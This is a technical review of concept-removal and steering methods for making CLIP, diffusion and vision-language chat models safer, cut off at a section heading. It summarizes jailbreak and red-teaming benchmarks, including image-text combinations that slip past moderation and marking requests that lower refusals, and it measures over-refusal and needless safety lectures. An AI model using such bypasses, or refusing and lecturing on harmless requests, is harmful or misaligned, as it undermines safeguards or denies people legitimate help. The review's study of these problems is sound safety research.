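If an encoder represents a stabbing the same way as a handshake, it can't be used to flag the stabbing. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes an encoder that keeps safe and unsafe content apart and lets the operator decide what to do. Its version of CLIP, HySAC, places embeddings in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the origin. This suits hierarchies, which have a few general items near the top and many specific ones below.

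HySAC treats an unsafe scene as a more specific version of a safe one, in the way that "a vase next to a handgun" adds something to "a vase". From the origin outward, the intended order is safe texts, safe images, unsafe texts and unsafe images. Each embedding q also has a cone that opens away from the origin, and training penalizes more specific versions of q that lie outside it. The angle between the cone's axis and its edge is

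ω(q) = arcsin(2K / (√κ · ‖q‖))

where K is 0.1, −κ is the curvature of the space and ‖q‖ is the length of q's spatial part. With κ = 1, the angle is 30° at a length of 0.4 and about 14° at 0.8, so more specific items have narrower cones.

To get a safe result, HySAC moves the query's embedding toward the origin until it reaches the typical distance of safe content, then searches from there. This put the safe counterpart first for 30.5% of unsafe captions, compared with 8.0% for Safe-CLIP. Removing the loss term that places unsafe texts in the cones of safe images reduced HySAC's rate to 1.4%. HySAC can also move a query outward, which put the unsafe counterpart first for 81.1% of unsafe captions, compared with 68.4% for the original CLIP and 47.7% for Safe-CLIP. Safe-CLIP had therefore unlearned much less than intended. The researchers said they would release HySAC without the outward option.

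The distance from the origin also serves as a classifier, but its reported accuracy is hard to trust. With a threshold of 0.52, HySAC recognized 99.5% of a set of nude images. For a mixed set of safe and unsafe images, the researchers report results at a threshold of 0.53, where HySAC wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe images and missed 6.8% of the unsafe ones. At 0.52, it would have flagged 43.7% of the safe images, none of which showed people. The reported accuracy of 78.9% on the mixed set also doesn't match the error rates at 0.53, which work out to about 88%.

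HySAC also loses much of the advantage of a shared encoder. Stable Diffusion's denoiser is built for ordinary CLIP embeddings, and Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that it would need adapting to use hyperbolic ones.

### SafeR-CLIP: moving each concept as little as possible

Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, keep the ordinary embedding space but object to the safe targets toward which Safe-CLIP moves unsafe inputs. In ViSU, for example, one unsafe caption describes a child beside a table with a gun on it, and its safe counterpart is about a cake next to some fruit. Another safe caption in the dataset, about a kid at a table with food, would be a much better match. Safe-CLIP ignores such alternatives and can even push the unsafe caption away from them, because its contrastive loss treats every other safe item in the batch as a wrong match.

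SafeR-CLIP makes three changes:

1. Before training, it uses the original CLIP to find the most similar safe caption in the whole collection for each unsafe caption. This caption and its image become the new target.
2. It replaces the contrastive redirection loss with one that has a single wrong answer, the unsafe counterpart. For an unsafe image v*, its unsafe caption t* and the new safe caption t̂, the loss is log(1 + exp(cos(V(v*), T₀(t*)) − cos(V(v*), T₀(t̂)))), where V is the retrained image encoder. Other safe captions no longer push the image away.
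3. Training starts with pairs that are already similar and adds harder ones later.

SafeR-CLIP's main benefit over Safe-CLIP is higher zero-shot accuracy, which is how often the model recognizes what is in a picture from class names alone. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, accuracy was 74.3% for the original CLIP, 52.2% for Safe-CLIP and 60.2% for SafeR-CLIP, so SafeR-CLIP recovers 8.0 of the 22.1 percentage points that Safe-CLIP loses. Some of the remaining loss has little to do with safety. When Yousaf and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on only the safe half of ViSU, accuracy fell to 67.3%, so about half of SafeR-CLIP's 14.1-point loss occurs even without redirection.

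Poorly matched pairs are also a problem for testing, because a model can't be expected to retrieve a safe counterpart that has little to do with the unsafe caption. The researchers therefore built NSFW-Caps, a benchmark of 1,000 quadruplets in which the unsafe caption changes only a detail, such as adding a handgun next to a vase. On this benchmark, SafeR-CLIP ranked the safe counterpart first for 79.5% of unsafe captions, compared with 35.4% for Safe-CLIP. On ViSU, the figures were 27.9% and 14.5%.

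With Stable Diffusion on I2P, 16.0% of images were inappropriate using SafeR-CLIP and 16.1% using Safe-CLIP, which the researchers had retrained under their own settings. Better destinations therefore preserved more of CLIP's abilities but did not make the generated images safer.

### ShieldCLIP: moving only what is unsafe

Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP both assume that every rewritten caption and every image generated from one is unsafe. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) found in *ShieldCLIP* that this assumption is often wrong. A caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office, and a harmless caption about an operating room may produce disturbing surgical images.

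Their new dataset, ViSUv2, has 195,000 quadruplets and labels each generated caption and each generated image separately. Its 578 harmful concepts come from the data behind Latent Guard, and the researchers grouped them into 28 categories. A language model rewrites each caption using a concept drawn at random from the 50 most similar to the caption, so that the result stays plausible. A language model labels the captions, and an image counts as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flags it.

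Only 52.3% of the generated pairs were labeled unsafe in both caption and image. By these labels, the other 47.7% contain at least one harmless item that the older methods would have moved unnecessarily. People who checked 1,000 pairs agreed with 86% of the caption labels and 81% of the image labels, but labeling errors alone can't account for all the harmless items. The classifiers labeled 39.3% of the images safe, and even if every disagreement were an unsafe image they had missed, about 20% of the images would still be harmless.

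ShieldCLIP's training treats the four possible cases differently.

| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of pairs | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% | Keeps both near their original embeddings |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% | Keeps the image; pulls the caption toward the original safe caption and the generated image |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% | Keeps the caption; pulls the image toward the original safe image and the generated caption |
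| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% | Pulls each toward its original safe counterpart and keeps the two matched with each other |

The next table compares the encoders in the researchers' tests. In the first five rows, lower is better. SMID is a collection of photographs with moral content. The researchers took images of violence, discrimination and similar subjects from it. The zero-shot row averages results on six benchmarks.

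| Test | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption returns a harmful image (ViSUv2) | 95.2% | 62.9% | 21.0% | 3.5% |
| Unsafe image returns a harmful caption (ViSUv2) | 95.4% | 71.2% | 23.1% | 20.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates a harmful image (I2P) | 38.1% | 21.8% | 16.8% | 3.5% |
| LLaVA gives a harmful description of a nude photograph | 58.6% | 14.6% | 17.4% | 12.5% |
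| LLaVA gives a harmful description of a SMID photograph | 8.8% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Zero-shot accuracy | 80.2% | 73.4% | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| FID of Stable Diffusion 1.4 (lower is better) | 14.7 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 17.8 |

The two search tests are biased toward ShieldCLIP because it was trained on other examples from the same dataset. Its lead in image generation is more convincing because I2P comes from a different source, and the ranking stayed the same when the researchers replaced NudeNet and Q16 with LlavaGuard, a classifier that was not used to label the data. In SDXL, ShieldCLIP reduced the share of harmful images on I2P from 33.6% to 4.6%, compared with 8.2% for Safe-CLIP.

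Both the new data and the new training objective help reduce harmful results. Training Safe-CLIP on ViSUv2 lowered its harmful share on I2P from 21.8% to 8.1%. ShieldCLIP's objective with the old data gave 7.4%, and the two together gave 3.5%. Labeling every generated item unsafe raised ShieldCLIP's share to 6.7%. These experiments measured only harmful results, so they don't test whether separate labels also spare harmless content, which was the main reason for introducing the labels.

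It is also unclear how much harmless content ShieldCLIP changes. Two language models classified only 12% and 22% of the I2P prompts as harmful. Even if every image from the larger group were harmful, more than 15 of the original 38.1 percentage points would have to come from prompts that read as harmless. To get down to 3.5%, ShieldCLIP must therefore alter the embeddings of many such prompts. These changes may be necessary, since a harmless prompt like "japanese body" can produce nudity. But the encoder may also treat anything unlike its safe training captions as unsafe. The FID test can't settle this because its prompts are COCO captions, as are most of those safe captions. ShieldCLIP's zero-shot accuracy falls by less than 2 points on average across six benchmarks, but these may understate the loss, since Safe-CLIP lost only 7 points on them and 22 on the 11 benchmarks that Yousaf and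 colleagues used.

A low share of harmful results can indicate a broken encoder. When Poppi and colleagues trained with only cosine terms, unsafe captions never returned a harmful image, but unsafe images returned a harmful caption every time, and the FID of generated images rose to 80.3.

Captioning has a different problem because a harmless description can be false. The paper includes a photograph of a sink full of red liquid. With the original encoder, LLaVA's caption described what appeared to be blood and suggested that someone was injured. With ShieldCLIP, the caption described a sink filled with water, with a black spoon floating in it. The test counts this as a success, but the caption would badly mislead a user who wanted to know what had happened.

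### SITH: editing named directions without training data

*From Weights to Concepts* introduced a method called SITH, which requires no unsafe images, no pairs and no training. It works on the attention heads in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder. A head decides which patches to read from, and a matrix W determines what it passes on. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, splits W into separate channels. For an input x, the head's contribution is

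xW = Σᵢ σᵢ (x·uᵢ) vᵢ

Each channel measures how much of the direction uᵢ is in the input and writes that amount of the direction vᵢ to the output, multiplied by the singular value σᵢ. Four layers with 16 heads each and 64 channels per head give 4,096 channels in total.

To name a channel, SITH uses a form of sparse coding to write vᵢ as a combination of five phrases from ConceptNet, a database of 1.35 million terms that includes explicit ones. The algorithm picks phrases one at a time and favors those similar to the ones already chosen, so the explanation stays coherent. One channel's phrases were "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two similar ones. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how closely the phrases relate to seven categories of unsafe content. For a rating of 4 or 5, SITH sets σᵢ to 0, so the channel writes nothing. Although a rating of 3 indicates a less certain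 link to unsafe content, SITH makes a more drastic edit in that case, setting σᵢ to −1 so that the channel writes the opposite of its usual direction.

The edit hardly changed CLIP's behavior. The table shows how often the safe counterpart was among the first ten results on ViSU.

| Query | Before the edit | After the edit | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption | 29.3% | 29.5% | 46.3% |
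| Unsafe image | 38.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |
| Safe caption | 75.1% | 74.5% | 69.2% |
| Safe image | 77.0% | 77.3% | 73.9% |

The small loss in performance on safe queries is therefore not much of an achievement. Safe-CLIP also started from different CLIP weights, so the last column is only a rough comparison. *From Weights to Concepts* presents the result as a safety improvement, but for captions the improvement is about 10 queries in 5,000.

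The same technique works much better on another problem. In a test with pictures of birds in front of the wrong habitat, removing the channels for backgrounds raised accuracy on the hardest group from 47.9% to 70.6%. Unsafe content may be harder to remove because it is spread over more channels, or over parts of the network that SITH doesn't edit. SITH doesn't change the text encoder, so an unsafe caption keeps the same embedding. It therefore can't protect Stable Diffusion, which uses only the text encoder.

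### What an outsider can inspect

SITH is the closest of these methods to a concept dictionary. An outsider can read the five phrases for each channel, see which channels the language model flagged, and restore one that seems harmless. But the phrases only approximate what each channel contains. Even with 50 phrases per channel, the reconstructions were imperfect, and some channels probably contain information that words can't describe.

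HySAC gives an outside observer one number for each input, its distance from the origin. It can also retrieve captions at several points between an unsafe image and the origin, showing a path from unsafe to harmless content. But the distance is a single scale from safe to unsafe that doesn't distinguish nudity from violence, so an operator can't use it to block one and allow the other.

Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and ShieldCLIP have no atoms. ShieldCLIP's list of 578 concepts describes its training data, and nothing in the finished encoder corresponds to a particular entry. The Safe-CLIP researchers share the captions in their training data, ViSU, only with verified researchers and withhold the unsafe images. An outsider who has the new encoder can still embed a phrase such as "a handgun on a table" with both the old and new versions and look up the nearest captions. This shows how realignment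 moved that phrase, but the outsider has to think of each phrase to try.

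## Steering chat models that read images

Realigning CLIP changes how a chat model represents a picture, but a request can be harmful even when the picture isn't. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image of drugs and syringes with a question about getting fast results with "this equipment". The question alone is harmless, and the picture could come from a health leaflet. Together they amount to a request for help with taking drugs, and the harm would be in the text of the answer. A filter for chat models therefore has to work on activations that combine the picture with the question.

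Recent models often miss combinations of images that are harmless individually but harmful together. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested chat models and moderation services on such combinations. When the images were joined into one picture, the systems detected between 10% (Alibaba's moderation service) and 71% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the harmful combinations.

Concepts that span both modalities also seem to be rare among SAE features. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) examined 5,000 features of an SAE trained on the chat model LLaVA-NeXT. A larger model named each feature twice, once from the image patches that activated it most and once from the words that did. They classified a feature as multimodal if the two names nearly matched, which was true of only 132 features. Another 2,291 were textual and 470 were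 visual. A looser criterion gave 223 multimodal features, and a stricter one gave 23. Even these features stand for one concept that can appear as an image or as text, and they may not capture a meaning that arises only from a picture and a question together.

### Building DACO's dictionary

Luo and colleagues call their method DACO, for Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control. They build its dictionary in four steps:

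1. They take the first name of every noun entry in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Without duplicates, this gives 15,661 concepts.
2. For each concept, they search CC-3M, a collection of captioned web images, for the 50 image-caption pairs that match it best. They also draw 50 pairs at random from the worst-matching quarter.
3. The chat model reads both sets, and the difference between the average activations at the last token becomes the concept's vector. They compute a separate vector for each of layers 15 to 19.
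4. A larger chat model, Qwen3-VL-32B, reads the concept's name and examples and scores how well it fits the description "Sensitive, Harmful, or Undesirable Concepts that Need Removal". It does the same for a description of desirable concepts.

The search in the second step ranks pairs by the distance

√(−ln s_image − ln s_text)

where the two s's are CLIP's similarities between the concept's name and the image or caption. A pair with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average as one with 0.5 and 0.5, but its distance is 1.55 instead of 1.18. The formula therefore favors pairs in which both the image and the caption show the concept.

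By the last token, the model has read the whole input, so the activation there can represent what the picture and text mean together. But each of DACO's examples shows the same concept in both the image and the text. To catch the question about syringes, the chat model itself must combine the two parts into something like "drug use", and the dictionary must have an atom for that concept. Including images in the examples still helps. With text-only examples, DACO's safety score on JailBreakV, a benchmark of requests designed to bypass safety training, fell from 0.903 to 0.848.

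The search can also return poor examples. For "refusal", the labeling prompt shows the captions "i take no credit for this art" and "i am currently not speaking to you", which have little to do with a chat model declining a request. Removing duplicate names merges different meanings of a word, so a photographer's shot and a gunshot would share one vector.

### Subtracting the undesirable part

The simpler of two ways to use the dictionary is oblique projection, which Luo and colleagues adapt from PaCE, the earlier method for language models. For each new activation z, it finds the coefficients c that minimize

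‖z − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁ + τ‖c‖²

This is sparse coding with an extra squared penalty, which spreads the weight over similar atoms instead of concentrating it on one. The filter then subtracts the terms for the undesirable concepts from z and keeps everything else, including the reconstruction error. In the earlier two-atom example, this leaves the person concept intact, whereas orthogonal projection also removes part of it.

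Solving for the coefficients at every generated token increases the time per token by 49%. The full version of DACO replaces the solver with an SAE, which adds only 15%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the SAE has 14,336 atoms, and Luo and colleagues set its decoder columns to the concept vectors before training. This gave modestly better results than training the same TopK SAE from a random start. The safety score on JailBreakV was 0.841 instead of 0.822, and the score on MMMU, which tests general ability with questions about images from 30 subjects, was 0.521 instead of 0.505.

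Training changes the atoms, so they need new labels. Luo and colleagues average the vectors of the most undesirable concepts and label an SAE atom undesirable if its cosine distance from this average is at most 0.11. They label desirable atoms in the same way. The filter then computes

ẑ = z − Σ_undesirable cᵢwᵢ + γ · Σ_desirable wᵢ

where the w's are SAE atoms, the c's are their current coefficients and γ is 0.7. It does this only while the model writes the first 50 tokens of its answer.

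The labeling rule is strict. Its cosine distance limit of 0.11 normally requires an atom to have a cosine of at least 0.89 with the average, so any two atoms that pass have a cosine of at least 0.58 with each other. DACO therefore suppresses a group of atoms that point in broadly the same direction, which represents "undesirable in general". It does not suppress an atom for a particular crime that points elsewhere, even if the labeling model gave that crime the highest possible score. Several averages would cover more kinds of harm, but Luo and colleagues chose one because it takes less computation.

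The evidence for the rule is that similarly rated concepts lie close together. Among the 1% of concepts rated most desirable, 72% had a nearest neighbor from the same 1%. This test covered desirable concepts, but a safety filter depends more on whether undesirable concepts lie close together.

In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a second SAE on the atoms of the first, so that atoms such as "truck" and "jeep" can both belong to the group "vehicle". They then steer chat models by whole groups of atoms. A filter could use such groups to treat weapons and drugs separately.

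### Results by model and judge

Luo and colleagues tested three chat models on JailBreakV and MM-SafetyBench, whose images often contain the harmful part of the request. Two automatic judges scored the answers. RoBERTa-SafeEdit gives each answer a probability of being safe. Qwen3Guard labels each answer safe, controversial or unsafe, and these labels count as 1, 0.5 and 0. In the table, "fixed vectors" means adding the ten most desirable concept vectors and subtracting the ten most undesirable ones, always at a strength of 0.7.

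| Model and method | MM-SafetyBench, RoBERTa | MM-SafetyBench, Qwen3Guard | JailBreakV, RoBERTa | JailBreakV, Qwen3Guard | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unsteered | 0.442 | 0.652 | 0.564 | 0.543 | 0.546 |
| Fixed vectors | 0.653 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.675 | 0.441 |
| Oblique projection | 0.771 | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.752 | 0.496 |
| DACO | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.903 | 0.841 | 0.521 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, unsteered | 0.715 | 0.669 | 0.303 | 0.203 | 0.346 |
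| Fixed vectors | 0.944 | 0.988 | 0.783 | 0.559 | 0.292 |
| Oblique projection | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.811 | 0.690 | 0.326 |
| DACO | 0.961 | 0.995 | 0.885 | 0.803 | 0.331 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, unsteered | 0.472 | 0.719 | 0.730 | 0.649 | 0.663 |
| Fixed vectors | 0.809 | 0.929 | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.532 |
| Oblique projection | 0.956 | 0.983 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.595 |
| DACO | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.620 |

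DACO has the highest safety scores for every model and judge, and it loses less general ability than the other two steering methods. On MM-SafetyBench, it is far ahead for Qwen but barely ahead of fixed vectors for LLaVA. A safety instruction in the prompt, which needs no access to activations, reduced Qwen's general ability about as much as DACO did (MMMU fell to 0.516) but raised the two MM-SafetyBench scores to only 0.607 and 0.711.

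JailBreakV is a weak test of whether the dictionary captures the combined meaning of an image and its text. Hu and colleagues had a safety model classify the benchmark's original requests, without the jailbreak wording. It flagged 65.36% of the image-text pairs, and 65.00% were also harmful judging by the text alone, so a filter that ignored the picture could do well. MM-SafetyBench is a better test because training with images makes a larger difference there. When Hu and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen2-VL-7B to refuse harmful requests, 98.9% of its answers on JailBreakV were safe after text-only training and 99.8% after training with images. On MM-SafetyBench, the figures were 75.3% and 94.5%.

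### Why decomposition costs less ability

A fixed vector changes every activation by the same amount, just as Concept Steerers subtracts the same phrase from every prompt. Subtracting the vector at a strength of 0.7 leaves 2.3 units of nudity in an activation that had three, and a higher strength would do more damage to harmless activations. Decomposition first estimates how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts only that amount.

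*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found the same problem with a single fixed vector that makes a model refuse. Although the vector came from text alone, it made models refuse unsafe images. It also made them refuse safe ones, and stronger steering reduced their general ability. Another solution, used in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), is to edit activations only in directions that harmless inputs hardly use, so the edit should have little effect on harmless requests.

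However, decomposition explains only part of DACO's result, because the last term of its formula is a fixed vector. The filter adds 0.7 units of every desirable atom to every activation, even for a question about algebra. Increasing γ made answers safer and lowered MMMU scores, as expected. Oblique projection adds no such vector, so it is a cleaner test of decomposition. It lowered Qwen's MMMU score by 5.0 points, compared with 10.5 for fixed vectors, and also did less damage to the other two models.

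The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to fixed vectors. Luo and colleagues took the steering strength for fixed vectors from earlier research, but examined DACO's settings on JailBreakV and MMMU, two of the benchmarks in the main table. A stronger competitor, which steers using activations from held-out MM-SafetyBench requests, reached safety scores of 0.931 and 0.909 on that benchmark with an MMMU score of 0.488. Plotting safety against ability at a range of strengths would show more clearly how much DACO gains.

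An operator can also use the dictionary without slowing the model down. Luo and colleagues grouped the SAE's atoms into 64 clusters and used the cluster centers as the starting point for fine-tuning. The resulting model scored 0.908 on safety and 0.519 on MMMU, compared with 0.872 and 0.499 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same safe answers.

### Who decides which concepts are undesirable

An operator sets DACO's policy with a single phrase, and Qwen3-VL scores some 15,000 nouns against it. In the four worked examples in the model's instructions, "weapon" gets 0.98 for undesirable and "love" gets 0.01, while "refusal" gets 0.99 for desirable and "violence" gets 0.03. Treating refusal as desirable in itself is a questionable choice for a chat model, because the filter strengthens desirable concepts in every answer.

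Changing the labeling model barely changed the scores. With InternVL3.5-38B in place of Qwen3-VL, safety on JailBreakV was 0.891 instead of 0.903, and MMMU was 0.527 instead of 0.521. Luo and colleagues conclude that the results don't depend on bias between Qwen models. But this test measured safety with RoBERTa-SafeEdit, so it can't show whether Qwen3Guard gives higher scores when Qwen3-VL labeled the dictionary. The large gains with RoBERTa-SafeEdit in the main table are better evidence against such a bias. Neither result shows whether people would agree with the labels.

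A hospital and a children's learning app would need different lists, and asking a model to apply a different policy may not be enough. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their own. A model that labels concepts could be as inflexible.

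### What automatic judges miss

The two judges' scores differ most for the unsteered models. Their average scores for the same Qwen answers on MM-SafetyBench were 0.442 and 0.652, so DACO's improvement is 0.548 or 0.332, depending on the judge. Much of the difference is in scores for advice. For example, the unsteered answers to health questions scored 0.928 with Qwen3Guard and 0.437 with RoBERTa-SafeEdit. Health, legal and financial advice and government decisions make up about a third of the benchmark, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The result for illegal activity is more convincing, since both judges scored the unsteered answers below 0.35 and DACO's at 0.98 or higher.

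Qwen3Guard's scores also count a controversial answer as half safe, so DACO's 0.841 on JailBreakV could mean that 84% of answers were safe and 16% unsafe, or that 68% were safe and 32% controversial. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) instead describes a strict mode that counts controversial cases as unsafe and a loose mode that counts them as safe. Reporting results in both modes would remove the ambiguity.

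Neither judge takes the picture as input. This matters less when the answer contains instructions for a crime than when it is harmful only because of what the picture shows. Hu and colleagues collected 100 unsafe answers of the second kind. The text-only version of the safety model Llama Guard 3 recognized none of them as unsafe, the version that reads images recognized five, and GPT-4o with a prompt written for the task recognized 84.

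An apologetic tone can also raise the safety rating that a judge model gives an answer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 language models pairs of answers that were identical except for an apology at the start of one. GPT-4 Turbo rated the apologetic version safer almost every time, and most of the others also preferred it. DACO's judges were not among the 11, but DACO makes answers sound more like refusals, so the same bias could affect its safety scores. One answer that Luo and colleagues present as safe begins with the garbled remark "I always don't think that is just a joke" before it declines to discuss military tactics. The answer is safe, but a safety score doesn't measure how well it is written.

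### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Luo and colleagues tested over-refusal with MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests with alarming details. The unsteered model refused 9% of them. The rate rose to 11% with DACO, 12% with oblique projection, 18% with fixed vectors and 22% with the safety prompt. DACO's increase is small, but the refusal rate doesn't include answers that comply with a needless lecture. In one example, the picture contained cigarettes and the user wanted an advertisement for a family beach. With DACO, the model warned about smoking before it gave the advertisement, and its answer was counted as compliance.

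MOSSBench wasn't built from DACO's concept list, so it doesn't show how steering affects harmless requests that mention an undesirable concept. The labeling prompt's examples for "weapon" include a caption about a gladiator choosing a sword, so a question about Roman gladiators might well activate the weapon atom. A direct test would ask harmless questions about every concept labeled undesirable and compare the steered and unsteered answers for both accuracy and refusals. Some of these questions could come from the 296 harmless image-text pairs in *CSR-Bench* (2026), which include violent idioms, professional jargon and questions about sensitive historical events.

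### Concept dictionaries in robots

Chat models can also do harm by marking things in images, because robots and other software can act on the marks. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models to mark something in an image instead of answering a question about it. The models refused harmful requests in this form 31 to 59 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. A filter tested only on written answers may therefore leave a serious gap.

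*SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a concept dictionary to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its filter adds up the coefficients of harmful concepts, weighted by how dangerous each one is. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter reduces the eight riskiest coefficients by 60%. On simulated tasks with hazards such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove, the filter cut the rate of harmful actions by the model OpenVLA from 84.7% to 7.8%. Success at normal tasks fell from 78.6% to 75.8%.

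The dictionary covers only hazards that someone has anticipated. In a test with another model, Qwen2.5-VL, a dictionary built for these tasks reduced the rate of harmful actions from 73.4% to 10.9%, but one built from a different set of household tasks reduced it only to 27.6%.

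## Does a feature that detects a concept also control it?

Even a dictionary that lists the right hazards makes a useful filter only if changing a feature changes what the model does. Filters that suppress features rely on a short argument:

1. The feature is active when the concept is in the picture and inactive when it is not.
2. The feature's atom carries the concept, so later layers of the model read the concept from that direction.
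3. Changing the feature's value therefore removes the concept and nothing else.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, that later layers can process the edited activation like any other.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, accept that SAE features detect concepts and locate them in an image well, but dispute that this makes the features suitable for controlling those concepts. They argue that editing a feature produces out-of-distribution activations, meaning ones unlike those in the model's normal use, and that these cause visible damage such as gray patches and ghostly outlines. Three of the five researchers also worked on SAEmnesia, so their criticism applies to their own filter too.

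Earlier results also cast doubt on the premise that the atom carries the concept. Setting SAeUron's top-scoring features to zero left the object in nearly all images, so the filter instead sets them to large negative values, which its SAE never produces by itself.

### How far the edits move the activations

In the earlier two-atom example, SAeUron's rule with a multiplier of −1 changed the coefficient of "nudity" from 1 to −2. A multiplier of −15, the middle of the range tested for SAeUron, changes the same coefficient to −30. The activation (2.6, 0.8) then becomes 2·d1 − 30·d2 = (−16, −24). This vector is more than ten times as long as the original and points in roughly the opposite direction.

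Cassano and colleagues measured the edit's actual effect in four SAE pipelines: SAeUron, SAEmnesia, G-SAE (a design from language models that also uses concept labels in training), and a published SAE for SDXL-Turbo. For each of the 20 objects in UnlearnCanvas, they generated an image with and without the edit and compared the activations of all patches. The first two columns of the table give the results for a multiplier in the middle of each method's range. The last column comes from a separate test on a larger set of images.

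| Pipeline | Values outside the normal range | Vector lengths outside the normal range | Images with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SAE for SDXL-Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Unedited images had artifact rates of 2% for Stable Diffusion and 1% for SDXL-Turbo. The chat model Qwen2-VL-7B judged the images and was told to look for large blobs, nearly uniform color and faint silhouettes. Eighteen people labeled a subset of 150 images and found artifacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images and in none of the unedited ones. The chat model found artifacts in 39.5% and 10% of the same images, respectively, so the automatic rates probably understate the damage from editing.

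The experiments show that these edits produce abnormal activations and damaged pictures, but the link between the two is less certain. G-SAE had the lowest artifact rate of the four, even though nearly all of its edited vectors had abnormal lengths. The multiplier of −15 is about twice as strong as the −7 that SAEmnesia needs on average, so SAEmnesia's usual edits should move activations less. The formula that Cassano and colleagues give for SAeUron and SAEmnesia leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, which SAeUron normally adds back. If their code also left it out, some of the shift in activations comes from poor reconstruction rather than steering.

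### Replacing patches instead of editing features

A filter can also use the features only as detectors. Cassano and colleagues call their version patch embedding replacement. At each denoising step, it does the following:

1. The SAE computes the feature values for every patch.
2. The filter marks a patch if at least one of the concept's selected features exceeds its average value on a validation set.
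3. It also marks the patches next to these.
4. It replaces the activation of each marked patch with that of an unmarked patch, chosen at random from the same image at the same step. In the rare case that every patch is marked, it uses random noise.

In a picture of a horse in a meadow, activations from the grass and sky replace those from the horse. All of these activations come from the model itself, and there is no multiplier to tune.

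The table compares the two kinds of edit using the same SAEs. Removal and retention are the UnlearnCanvas measures for objects. SDXL-Turbo has no style score because nobody had fine-tuned it on the benchmark's pictures.

| Pipeline and edit | Object removed | Other objects retained | Styles retained | Images with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, features edited | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 57.0% |
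| SAeUron, patches replaced | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia, features edited | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia, patches replaced | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE, features edited | 78.1% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 43.1% |
| G-SAE, patches replaced | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 22.5% |
| SDXL-Turbo, features edited | 13.9% | 85.6% | – | 61.0% |
| SDXL-Turbo, patches replaced | 14.4% | 86.1% | – | 8.0% |

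Artifacts became much rarer in all four pipelines. SDXL-Turbo had the lowest artifact rate, 8%, but this result is the least impressive because the object remained in about 86% of the images. The G-SAE results are more convincing because patch replacement removed more objects and produced fewer artifacts.

Human raters also preferred patch replacement to SAEmnesia's usual edit. Twenty-six participants compared 47 pairs of images, making 1,183 judgments in total. They favored patch replacement in 95.5% of the 927 judgments that were not ties. In 231 of the 256 ties, however, they rated both images as bad.

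The improvement varied widely between objects. With SAeUron's features, the artifact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears. For dogs it only fell from 56.9% to 52.9%, and for humans it stayed at 31.4%. For SAEmnesia, Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. The lack of improvement for humans is a problem for a safety filter, since much of what it has to remove involves people.

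Detection is also less complete than the argument against editing suggests. With SAeUron's features, the filter removed 85.4% of objects when it included the extra ring of patches from step 3, but only 49.1% when it didn't. Either the neighboring patches contain information about the object that the features miss, or the generator redraws the object from what is left at its edges.

SAeUron's usual edit averages 82.3%, slightly below the 84.4% for patch replacement, but its scores come from the same low-scoring rerun as in the SAEmnesia comparison. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, got 89.4% when they ran SAeUron themselves, so the low figure seems to reflect the settings of one rerun. That rerun removed more objects and retained less than the original, which suggests it used stronger edits, which would also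 cause more artifacts.

Patch replacement overwrites everything in a patch, including any harmless content, so it removes more than the concept. These scores don't measure that loss. Editing a "nudity" feature could in principle leave a clothed person in the picture, while replacing the patches is more likely to remove some or all of the person and fill the space with background.

### The same gap in language models

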